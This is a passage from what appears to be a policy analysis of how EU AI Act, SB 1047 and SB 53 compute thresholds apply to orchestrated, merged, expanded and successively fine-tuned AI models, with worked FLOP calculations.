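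If the company trained its coding specialist specifically so that the orchestrator could hand programming work to it, then that training took place before deployment and was meant to let the orchestrator do more. The same recital lists the tools a model has access to among the criteria for designating it as a systemic-risk model, and the guidelines ask providers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect their model to use. Both passages suggest that a model's capabilities include what it can do with its tools. On this argument, if a specialist is such a tool, its training compute should count toward the orchestrator's total.

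The Commission's list of exclusions weakens this argument considerably. Providers need not count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, or a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. Both kinds of model help determine the parameters of the finished model. A specialist that only answers the orchestrator's requests changes none of the orchestrator's parameters, so it would be strange to count its training and leave out the teacher's. The guidelines do add up compute when a provider merges the weights of several models, so the Commission considered combinations and specified one kind. The inference is not conclusive, since the Commission says the list may change as technology evolves.

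In EU law, recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Article 51(2) counts only the compute used for a model's own training, so the compute used to train the specialist does not count toward another model's total.

A court might look past the wording to the purpose of the rule. If four connected models could do everything that a leading model can, they might pose the same danger. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI *models*, so even its statement of the danger refers to models. Adding up components would also create a problem of fair notice. A developer that sells one model to a thousand customers cannot know which other models each customer will connect to it, so it could not tell when it had to notify the Commission. This objection has much less force when one company trains all four models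 for one product. A court that wanted to stretch the rule would probably start there, although the text gives it little help. (Whether lawmakers ought to write such a rule is a separate question.)

### Designation under Annex XIII

More practically, the Commission could designate the orchestrator as a model with systemic risk even though its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The first criteria in Annex XIII are the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. Recital 111 mentions others, including the number of users and the model's autonomy, scalability and tools.

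The Commission could plausibly treat the three specialists as the orchestrator's tools and test the product as a whole, though this is not an official interpretation. If the orchestrator performed as well as the most advanced models when it had those tools, the results would support designation. Recital 111 gives some support for assessing a model in use, since it notes that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. The help desk accepts that tool use can be decisive, but it does not say that another general-purpose model counts as a tool, and it describes the Commission's thinking about agents as preliminary.

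Designating the orchestrator could achieve much of what adding up the compute would, because its provider would have to evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. According to the help desk, this includes considering the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. A serious assessment would then have to cover what the orchestrator can do with the three specialists.

Even so, designation would apply to the orchestrator, not the assembly. The test in Article 51 is whether "a general-purpose AI model" has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The annex uses the same phrase in its opening line, as quoted in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The resulting safety duties fall on the model's provider. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the compute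 threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, but it does not mention classifying systems instead of models.

If a different company had trained each model in the four-model product, only the orchestrator's developer would take on the extra duties, even if a fifth company had built and sold the product. If the product's owner replaced the orchestrator with another model trained from scratch, the Commission would have to make a new designation. If the orchestrator were an ordinary program instead of a model, the Commission could not designate it. It would have to choose one of the specialists and argue that the others were that model's tools.

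Designation also comes later than notification, which can be due before training starts. The provider of a model below the threshold has no duty to notify, so the Commission or its scientific panel must first find the model. The extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

### The compute spent on running the assembly

Inference compute, the operations used to run a model after training, does not count toward the thresholds either. This can exclude a large amount of compute for a composite system, because it may pass one request through several models, often more than once.

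A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, at 2 operations per parameter for each forward pass. A task in which the four smaller models process a million tokens between them therefore takes about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. After 100 million such tasks, the product has used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold, but the compute figure for each model is still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

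The texts exclude this compute in slightly different ways. Article 51(2) counts compute used for training, and Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment". SB 53 counts the original training run and later changes to the model. Ansari compared the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

The guidelines tell providers to monitor their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" to find out whether cumulative *training* compute has reached the threshold. The lifecycle includes the period when people use the model, so a provider must add the compute it uses to fine-tune the model after release, but it does not add the compute it uses to answer customers' requests. The exception is output that the provider uses as non-public training data. The forward passes that generated this data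 count toward the model trained on it.

One practical reason to leave out ordinary use is that a developer can estimate its training compute in advance, while inference compute depends on how many customers it attracts and what they ask for. If a law added the two together, an unchanged model could cross the threshold just by becoming popular. The total might be a reasonable measure of reach, which is already among the designation criteria, but it would no longer measure how much compute went into making the model capable.

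### How California's SB 1047 covered combinations

A statute can still cover combinations explicitly. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed the next month, covered some of them. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "covered model" for the period before 2027 as a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, or one that a developer made by fine-tuning such a model above a separate threshold. It also defined "covered model derivatives" to include a copy of a covered model "combined with other software".

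The bill's drafters knew that the other software could be AI, because they wrote "other software, including other models" in a clause excluding certain harms. The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Before training a covered model, the developer would also have had to explain how its tests would assess the risks from later modifications. The bill defined those modifications to include giving a model access to tools and integrating it into other software.

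But every derivative had to start from a copy of a covered model. In the larger example set, each model took 3.84 × 10^25 operations, so none was a covered model and their combination was not a derivative. If the company had replaced the orchestrator with a model trained on 1.5 × 10^26 operations, that model would have met both the compute and cost conditions. Its training would have cost about $105 million at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations. Connecting it to the three specialists would then have created a derivative, and the developer would have had to consider the risks of the whole combination. The specialists' compute would have made no difference in either case.

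The bill's supporters presented this limit as an advantage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 2024 hearing, stressed that the requirements would affect only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The version it analyzed treated combining a covered model with other software as a modification. The enrolled text kept that definition and also listed the combination as a separate kind of derivative.

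Another part of SB 1047 came closer to adding up compute across models. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to have procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Training all four larger models on one cluster would have used 1.54 × 10^26 operations and cost about $108 million on the same estimate, so the procedures would arguably have applied. But the customer could have truthfully answered that it planned to train four smaller models. The operator would have known about the project, but the bill's duties for developers would still not have applied.

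### SB 53's exclusion for combined harm

SB 53, which California enacted a year after the veto, has no category for derivatives. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions combinations only in an exclusion, which covers harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software unless the model contributed materially to the harm.

The exclusion matters only for a product that contains a frontier model. Suppose a frontier model orchestrates the three larger specialists, and the coding specialist carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage with no meaningful human oversight. If the orchestrator planned the attack and divided up the work, it probably contributed materially, and the exclusion would not apply. If it only translated the user's request into English, the orchestrator's developer could argue that the harm falls outside the definition. The statute does not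 define how large a contribution must be to count as material, and it would be hard to establish whether a model contributed materially in a system where models pass work back and forth.

The question of contribution does not arise when all four models are below the threshold, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to a frontier developer and a frontier model, and the four-model product has neither. If its maker were a frontier developer because of another model, the law would encourage but not require it to report a critical safety incident involving the four smaller models.

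## When does combining models create one model with a summed total?

Four models connected by an orchestrator remain four models, but combining their parameters can produce a single model. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers who create a model by "combining model weights", for example by merging or averaging them, to include the compute that trained those weights in the new model's total. The same rule applies to weight initialization, when a developer starts training a new model from existing weights instead of random numbers.

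If the company in the smaller example merged its four models into one, all 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP would count toward that model. The systemic-risk presumption would apply, and the company would have to notify the Commission. A merger differs from an orchestrator because all four training runs help set the parameters of one network.

### Averaging and task arithmetic

The simplest way to merge models is to average them, one parameter at a time. For n models with the same architecture:

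θ_merged = (θ_1 + θ_2 + ... + θ_n) / n

Each θ is one model's full list of parameters. If a parameter is 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in the four models, it becomes 0.3 in the merged one. The merged model still has 70 billion parameters, so it takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. The company could then delete the originals.

Plain averaging rarely works for models trained separately from scratch. Two networks can learn the same skill in different places, so parameters in the same position may do unrelated jobs, and their average may do neither. Researchers have found ways to rearrange one network to match another first, but developers mostly merge models that share a starting point. A plain average of the four example models would probably be much worse than any of them, and it would still count as 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP. (The provider could contest the classification with poor test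 scores.)

Erben and colleagues raise a milder version of this problem. When a developer merges two independently trained models, the compute adds up but capabilities don't grow in proportion, so a strict count could discourage a useful technique. They still recommend adding the compute that was unique to each model.

The word "unique" matters even within a single training run. Developers often average checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Suppose the company saves a 70-billion-parameter model after 12, 13, 14 and 15 trillion tokens, then averages the four copies. Adding up the training compute of all four copies would give 2.27 × 10^25 FLOP, but the run used only 6.3 × 10^24, because each checkpoint builds on the one before it. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute each checkpoint adds.

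Task arithmetic also joins parameters. A developer fine-tunes one base model for several tasks and subtracts the base's parameters from each result. Each difference, called a task vector, records what the fine-tuning changed. The developer then adds the vectors to the base:

θ_new = θ_0 + λ × [(θ_1 − θ_0) + ... + (θ_n − θ_0)]

Here θ_0 is the base model, and λ controls how strongly the changes apply. If λ is 1/n, the result is the average of the fine-tuned models. Both methods therefore raise the same counting question, which is how to treat the base model's compute.

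### Does a shared base count once?

Suppose the company pre-trains one base model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and makes four versions of it, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning for each. It then merges the four versions. There are two ways to calculate the total:

Base counted once: 6.3 × 10^24 + 4 × (3 × 10^23) = 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Base counted four times: 4 × (6.3 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^23) = 2.64 × 10^25 FLOP

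The first total is under the EU threshold and the second is far over it. Neither the annex nor the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines settles which is right.

A literal reading of the annex supports counting the shared training four times, because the annex includes the compute used to train the combined weights, and each of the four sets of weights took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to produce. This method is also easier for a company that merges other developers' models, since the company may know the models' reported totals but not how much training they share.

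The case for counting the base once is much stronger, because Article 51(2) refers to the amount of computation used for a model's training, and 1.89 × 10^25 of the operations in the larger total never took place. Counting the base repeatedly would also produce absurd results. Averaging a model with an exact copy of itself leaves it unchanged, but its total would double from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

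The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft of the guidelines, supports the same conclusion. It generally treated instances of a model that one company developed from the same large pre-training run as versions of one model. They became distinct models for the systemic-risk rules only if the changes significantly altered the risk, which the draft presumed when the changes used more than roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning here uses a tenth of that. The final guidelines dropped the distinction between models and versions, but they still treat a provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle.

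Erben and colleagues would count any shared base once and add the compute spent on specializing each version. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, but it is the clearest guidance available on this point. The right figure is very probably 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Even with the base counted once, the merged model would exceed the threshold if each of the four versions had more than 9.25 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning, or about 15 percent of the base's compute. In the earlier example, each version had 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning. Once the company merges them, all four rounds of fine-tuning have shaped one set of parameters, so the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

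### Mixture-of-experts models built from existing models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which subnetworks, called experts, process each token. Developers usually train the whole network together, so there is no compute from earlier models to add. But they can also build a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. In one method, they take the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, from each model and use them as the experts. They average the remaining layers, then train the combined network so that the router learns where to send each token.

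Combining existing models into a mixture-of-experts joins their parameters, although most are kept side by side instead of being averaged. The consultation draft named mixture-of-experts as a case in which the compute of the original models counts toward the final one. The final rule no longer mentions mixture-of-experts, but it covers "integrating pre-existing model weights", which describes the technique well.

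Suppose the company combines its four independently trained models in this way and trains the result on another trillion tokens, with each token using about 70 billion parameters. The extra training takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding this to the compute used to train the four original models gives about 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommend using the compute of the largest constituent model instead of the sum. They argue that a combined model, like an ensemble, mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. Under this method, the example would come to about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, including the extra training. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and say that regulators may have to reconsider the method if that happens.

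Their approach is hard to reconcile with the rest of their advice. They recommend adding the compute of both models when a developer trains separate ones for text and images and fuses them before release. It is not obvious why two language models inside one network should count differently. The wording of the Commission's rule favors the sum, so a provider that relied on the largest-model method would take a legal risk.

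### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger network, adds new parameters and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from random numbers, because part of it already works. Under the Commission's rule on weight initialization, the total is:

C_total = C_small + C_growth

If the company expanded one of its 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP models and used another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the larger version, the total would be 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) had expected the AI Act to count both stages, but thought it unclear whether the US executive order would.

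They were also concerned that adding up the compute from each stage would still leave a gap. They estimated that expansion saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch, so a developer could match a model above the threshold while keeping its own model's total below it.

The range comes from several experiments that used different methods. One method saved 44.7 percent on BERT-Base, an early language model, and 22.5 percent on GPT2-Medium. The highest figure, 76.4 percent, came from an image model, but the same method saved 39.2 percent on BERT-Base. BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen at 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure this kind of saving.

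The smaller model's own training can also use up much of the benefit. Suppose a model would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, and the company grows it from one of its existing models instead. If the savings apply only to training the larger network, the totals are:

| Saving on the larger network | Growth compute | Total with the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.83 × 10^25 |
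| 50 percent | 7.5 × 10^24 | 1.38 × 10^25 |
| 76 percent | 3.6 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |

Only the most optimistic case avoids the threshold. A smaller starting model would leave more room, though it might also save less.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose lower thresholds for expanded models: 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 on a more cautious view. These thresholds would cover the last case in the table. They would also cover some models that no one would regulate if their developers had trained them from scratch. For example, an expanded model with a total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a compute saving of 20 percent is equivalent to one trained from scratch with 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the present threshold.

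### A trained router over frozen models

A company might also train a router and leave its four models frozen, so their parameters do not change. The simplest router reads each request and sends it to one model, which answers alone. Training a router with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens would take only about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The four models contribute only their outputs, and Erben and colleagues treat this as an ensemble, so they would not add up the compute.

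It is harder to classify a router that works inside the network and mixes the frozen models' internal signals layer by layer. To train it, the computer has to pass the error back through the frozen layers, even though it does not update them. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter, compared with six for a parameter in training:

C ≈ (6 × P_trained + 4 × P_frozen) × D

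Training the router on 10 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP if each token passes through 70 billion frozen parameters and the billion-parameter router. This is roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP that trained the four models, so the total depends almost entirely on whether the earlier training counts.

The Commission's rule does not mention frozen weights, but the phrase about integrating existing weights seems to cover them, since a network contains its frozen parameters as well as its new ones. The company could reply that it trained only a router and left each of the four models intact. One sensible, though unofficial, test is to count models as parts of one network if they exchange internal values at each layer, and as separate models if they exchange finished text.

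### Reward and value models

Some models, such as reward models and value models, help train another model without becoming part of it. A reward model scores the main model's answers. A value model predicts what score an unfinished answer will receive, which helps the training process identify the steps that made an answer better or worse than expected. The European Commission lets providers leave the compute used to train either kind out of the main model's total.

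In the running example, the company could use its document reader as a reward model while training the orchestrator. The reader's scores would influence the orchestrator's parameters, but the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the reader would not count toward the orchestrator's total. That compute would count if the company instead averaged the reader's parameters into the orchestrator's.

The exclusion covers only the training of these auxiliary models. Running them during the main model's training appears to count under the Commission's general rule on compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Scoring 100 billion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter reader would add about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2 percent of the orchestrator's original total.

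When the auxiliary model is frozen, Erben and colleagues likewise count only the compute used to run it. They argue that nobody can reliably work out how much of an auxiliary model's training carries over into the main model. But they would count the training of both models if the two train together and depend on each other. Value models often train with the main model in this way, so the Commission's exclusion is broader than the one Erben and colleagues recommend.

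Small amounts of compute can still matter at this stage. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, using a frozen copy for comparison. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some five orders of magnitude less than the model's original training. The model's average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

For the smaller example set, the EU rules produce these totals:

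| Method | What the company joins | Compute counted in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator or voting ensemble | Outputs | 6.3 × 10^24 for each model, with no sum |
| Router that picks one frozen model per request | Outputs | Probably the same |
| Average of four independently trained models | Parameters | 2.52 × 10^25 |
| Average or task arithmetic with four versions of one base | Parameters | 7.5 × 10^24, if the base counts once |
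| Mixture-of-experts model built from four independent models | Parameters, mostly side by side | Probably 2.56 × 10^25 |
| Expansion of one model with 5 × 10^24 of new training | Parameters, copied into a larger network | 1.13 × 10^25 |

### Merged models under SB 53

California's SB 53 has no rule on merging. Its counting clause covers the original training run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular. This wording fits an expanded model, which has one predecessor and one later stage of training. It also fits four versions of a shared base, because there was only one original run, which would count once, and the clause includes any later fine-tuning.

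The clause is much less clear about models trained independently. The four larger example models have a combined training compute of 1.54 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. If the company averaged them, a regulator could argue that the merged model was trained with all of that compute. In the copy of the statute on the legal database Counsel Stack, the count "shall include" the listed items, so the list may not be exhaustive.

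The company would argue that it took one foundation model, trained with 3.84 × 10^25 operations, and modified it by averaging in three others. Averaging takes about four operations for each of the 400 billion parameters, a negligible 1.6 × 10^12 in total. On this reading, the merged model stays far below the threshold. The regulator has the better argument about how the model was made, since all four runs shaped its parameters, but the singular wording gives the company a real defense.

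A company that merged four models from *other* developers would have a second defense. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that only downloaded and averaged the models would have used almost no computing power. The merged model might therefore qualify as a frontier model without making the company a frontier developer.

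## How is fine-tuning compute counted, and who becomes responsible?

Most companies that build on another developer's model fine-tune it, meaning they train it further for their own purpose, rather than merge it with other models. Rules based on a compute threshold must then specify how much of the new training counts toward the model's total, and which company must act if the total passes the threshold. The EU has separate rules for these two questions, and a model can pass 10^25 FLOP without any company clearly having a duty to report it.

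### A provider's own later training

Under the EU's lifecycle rule, a provider's later training of its own model counts toward that model's compute total. The European Commission also counts training that others, such as contractors, do on the provider's behalf. It is less clear who is doing the training when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online interface. The Commission decides these cases individually and treats control over the model's weights as an important factor. So if the weights never leave the provider's servers, the training may count as the provider's own, even if the customer chose the data and paid for the computing.

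"Training compute" also has two meanings in the guidelines. To check whether a model has reached 10^25 FLOP, a provider counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data. For other purposes, if the model does not pose systemic risk, the term covers only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters.

The difference can be large in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training favors the ones that score best. Suppose a company generates 100 attempts of equal length and trains on the best 10. At 2 operations for generating a token and 6 for training on it, the totals for each parameter and each token of an attempt's length are:

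Generating: 100 × 2 = 200

Training: 10 × 6 = 60

Generation takes 200 of the 260 operations, or 77 percent of the compute. All 260 seem to count toward the cumulative total, because the Commission includes compute used to produce data that is later discarded. Under the narrower meaning, a company could argue that only the 60 not spent on generation count. The narrower meaning also applies when another company modifies a model that does not pose systemic risk.

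### The one-third rule

The Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute:

C_modification > C_original / 3

For one of the smaller example models, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier trains all of the model's parameters, the parameter count cancels out and the test compares only amounts of training data. The example models were each trained on 15 trillion tokens, so such a modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

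The AI Office's earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A company would have reached it by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens, or a 7-billion-parameter model on about 71 billion. The Commission switched to a relative threshold so that the same modification would count equally on large and small models. For the example models, this raised the threshold 700-fold.

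Some modifiers will not know how much compute the original model took. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission replaces the original's compute with a legal threshold:

| Original model | Figure that replaces its compute | Line for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Poses systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

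For an example model, the second threshold is 63 times lower than one-third of the original model's actual training compute. A modifier therefore has good reason to look up the original model's number of parameters and training tokens, which are enough to estimate that compute.

A modifier that passes the test takes on the basic duties, but only for its own changes. For example, it must document what it did and summarize the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the EU presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen such a large change when it assessed the risks.

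A small amount of training can greatly change a model's behavior and risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that the one-third threshold may be insufficient for such changes. For instance, a company could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests while staying far below the threshold.

Two alternatives would assess the modified model itself. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring how much the modification changes the model's capabilities or its answers to individual questions, with compute and data as possible proxies. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) would keep a compute threshold but combine it with a check for new or increased risks. Either approach would cover more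 of the dangerous cases but make it harder for a company to know in advance whether it would become a provider. The Commission has some flexibility because its test is only indicative, and the legal question remains whether the change was significant.

### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose company A releases the weights of one of the example models, which it trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Company B trains the model further and releases its own version. Company C does the same with B's version, and company D with C's. Each adds 1.89 × 10^24 FLOP:

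| Version | Compute added | Share of A's original compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| B | 1.89 × 10^24 | 30 percent | 8.19 × 10^24 |
| C | 1.89 × 10^24 | 30 percent | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| D | 1.89 × 10^24 | 30 percent | 1.2 × 10^25 |

None of the additions reaches one third. Measured against the version each company received, the shares are lower, at 23 percent for C and 19 percent for D. But C's version exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and D's exceeds it by more. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, each addition would cost about $1.3 million, but it would also require 4.5 trillion tokens of data.

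If A had done all this training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission once it knew that the second addition would take the model over the threshold. But A did not train the later versions or ask anyone to. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines contain no rule on who is responsible for a modification below one third, and suggests that the original provider implicitly remains responsible. That would make A responsible for versions it may never have seen, since the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes.

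Orrick suggests that providers demand this information by contract. This is difficult for a model with open weights, because the EU's open-source exemptions depend on a license that lets anyone modify the model freely. A could lose those exemptions if its license included reporting duties and audit rights.

Company C is the more natural candidate for responsibility, since its training took the model over the threshold. The Commission could decide that this significantly changed the systemic risk, despite the 30 percent figure. Orrick also notes an exception for a company that releases a modified model under its own name or trademark, and Article 3(3) of the Act includes that condition in its definition of a provider. But the Commission states that a modifier becomes a provider only if it makes a significant change, so a new name alone may not be enough.

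If C counts as the provider, it has to notify. C started from existing weights, so under the rule that covers merged weights, the earlier training also counts toward its total, which is above 10^25.

In its draft guidelines, the AI Office proposed to treat a modifier as a systemic-risk provider if the original model was below the threshold, the combined compute was above it, and the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to. The Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks, because the original provider had no duty to do so. The rule would have applied to C but not to D, because D would have been modifying a model that already posed systemic risk. The draft set a separate threshold of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifying such models.

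The final guidelines omit the combined-compute rule. Under them, no company in the chain clearly has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate C's version as a systemic-risk model, but it would have to decide which company was the provider.

The result is also uncertain if one outside company makes all three additions, which total 5.67 × 10^24 FLOP, or 90 percent of the original compute. According to Orrick, the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier's successive changes are counted together, but the firm advises companies to keep a running count because the Act emphasizes cumulative compute.

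| Who makes the three additions | Result in the EU |
|---|---|
| The original provider | Same model, total of 1.2 × 10^25; must notify |
| One outside company, in a single training run | Becomes the provider; must notify |
| One outside company, in three separate runs | Same result if the runs add up, which is unsettled |
| Three unrelated companies | Nobody clearly has to notify |

Adding up the compute from all of one company's fine-tuning runs would be sensible, because otherwise the company could avoid becoming a provider by pausing its training and starting again. This would not help when the runs are done by three unrelated companies.

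### Whose compute counts in California?

California's SB 53 also counts later training. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and has therefore trained a frontier model.

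The law does not say who must have done the original training run. If a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25, the result can plausibly count as a frontier model. But SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers. To be one, a company must have trained a frontier model or begun to, and must itself have used, or plan to use, enough computing power in training that model to reach the level in the statute's technical specifications.

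On the natural reading, another company's compute does not count toward the second part. The statute refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the company in this example has used only 2 × 10^25 operations. If everyone's compute counted, the second part would be redundant, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet it.

A regulator could argue the opposite, because the technical specifications include the original run without naming who performed it. On this reading, a modifier meets them by completing a model whose total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Other parts of the law make this argument less persuasive. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it told the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on developers who are "themselves at the frontier".

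On the natural reading, a frontier model can exist without a frontier developer. If every figure in the chain were ten times larger, C's version would have taken 1.01 × 10^26 operations in total, but A would have used only 6.3 × 10^25 and each of the others 1.89 × 10^25, so none of them would have duties under SB 53. Nor would a company that took an openly released frontier model and made it more dangerous with a modest amount of fine-tuning.

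SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified" version of its own model. The law sets no compute figure for what counts as substantial. Large frontier developers decide that themselves and explain their method in their published safety frameworks.

### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

Executive Order 14110 did not mention fine-tuning in its 10^26 threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos saw this as a possible loophole, because a developer could train a model below the threshold and then raise its capabilities with a second round of training that was also below it. The Commerce Department's proposed rule did mention fine-tuning, but it never took effect.

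Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Less fine-tuning would have produced only a derivative of the original. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was 30 percent of the bill's main compute threshold, close to the EU's one third, but it did not vary with the size of the original training run.

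The fine-tuning rule also applied only when the starting model was above 10^26 operations, so, as Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, fine-tuning a model below that threshold would not have counted. One of the larger example models, trained with 3.84 × 10^25 operations, could have received another 7 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning and ended at 1.08 × 10^26 without becoming a covered model. SB 53 closes this gap for a developer that does all the training itself.

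### Should small amounts of fine-tuning count?

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons. First, scaling laws describe how performance depends on pre-training compute, and there was no comparable evidence for pre-training and fine-tuning compute combined. Second, fine-tuning usually used only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, too little to make much difference. The largest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14 percent. Third, developers fine-tune the same model many times, often without the original provider's involvement, so measuring every version would be burdensome.

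They still thought fine-tuning mattered, citing estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. They wanted regulators to address these improvements through tests of the improved model, repeated periodically and whenever a developer produces a new model family.

Pistillo and Villalobos took a middle position. They wanted to count any fine-tuning large enough to amount to further general training, and they looked for the smallest increase in compute that would produce a detectable improvement. They did not want to count the training that makes models follow human preferences. They also agreed that regulators could not track every fine-tuned model, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

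Their figure comes from the scaling law in a well-known 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. They estimated that loss in that study varied by about 1 percent by chance, so a developer would need an improvement of about 2 percent to be 95 percent confident that it was real. With an exponent of 0.15 for compute, the required increase is:

C_new / C_old = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An extra 14.4 percent of compute should therefore lower the loss by 2 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos rounded the compute figure up and proposed that fine-tuning should count once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They also suggested requiring developers to report when their fine-tuning exceeds that threshold.

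The calculation extrapolates from pre-training, and Pistillo and Villalobos did not test it on fine-tuned models. It is also very sensitive to the exponent. With Kaplan and colleagues' value of about 0.05, the same 2 percent improvement would take extra compute equal to about 50 percent of the original. Loss on general text is also a poor guide to what a model has learned from data chosen for one task. Pistillo and Villalobos show three families of models whose test scores changed after fine-tuning that used less than 10 percent of the original compute, so the 15 percent line would have excluded all three. One was Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematics.

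The rule is easier to defend as an administrative measure. It would exclude most of the 80,000 Llama versions. In the chain, each addition is 30 percent of the original, so the rule would count all of them and C's version would be over the EU threshold. The rule would still not settle which company had to report. Its cutoff is also sharp, so a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could receive 14 percent more, reach 1.08 × 10^25 and still count as 9.5 × 10^24.

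### The growth of reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler's second reason, that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter, no longer holds for some important models. For example, *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes a coding model that Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor continued Kimi's general training on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

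In one kind of task, the model receives a working codebase with a feature removed and must rewrite that feature. Automated tests check the result and provide the reward. A single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. This kind of training can use far more compute than teaching a model to follow instructions from a small set of examples.

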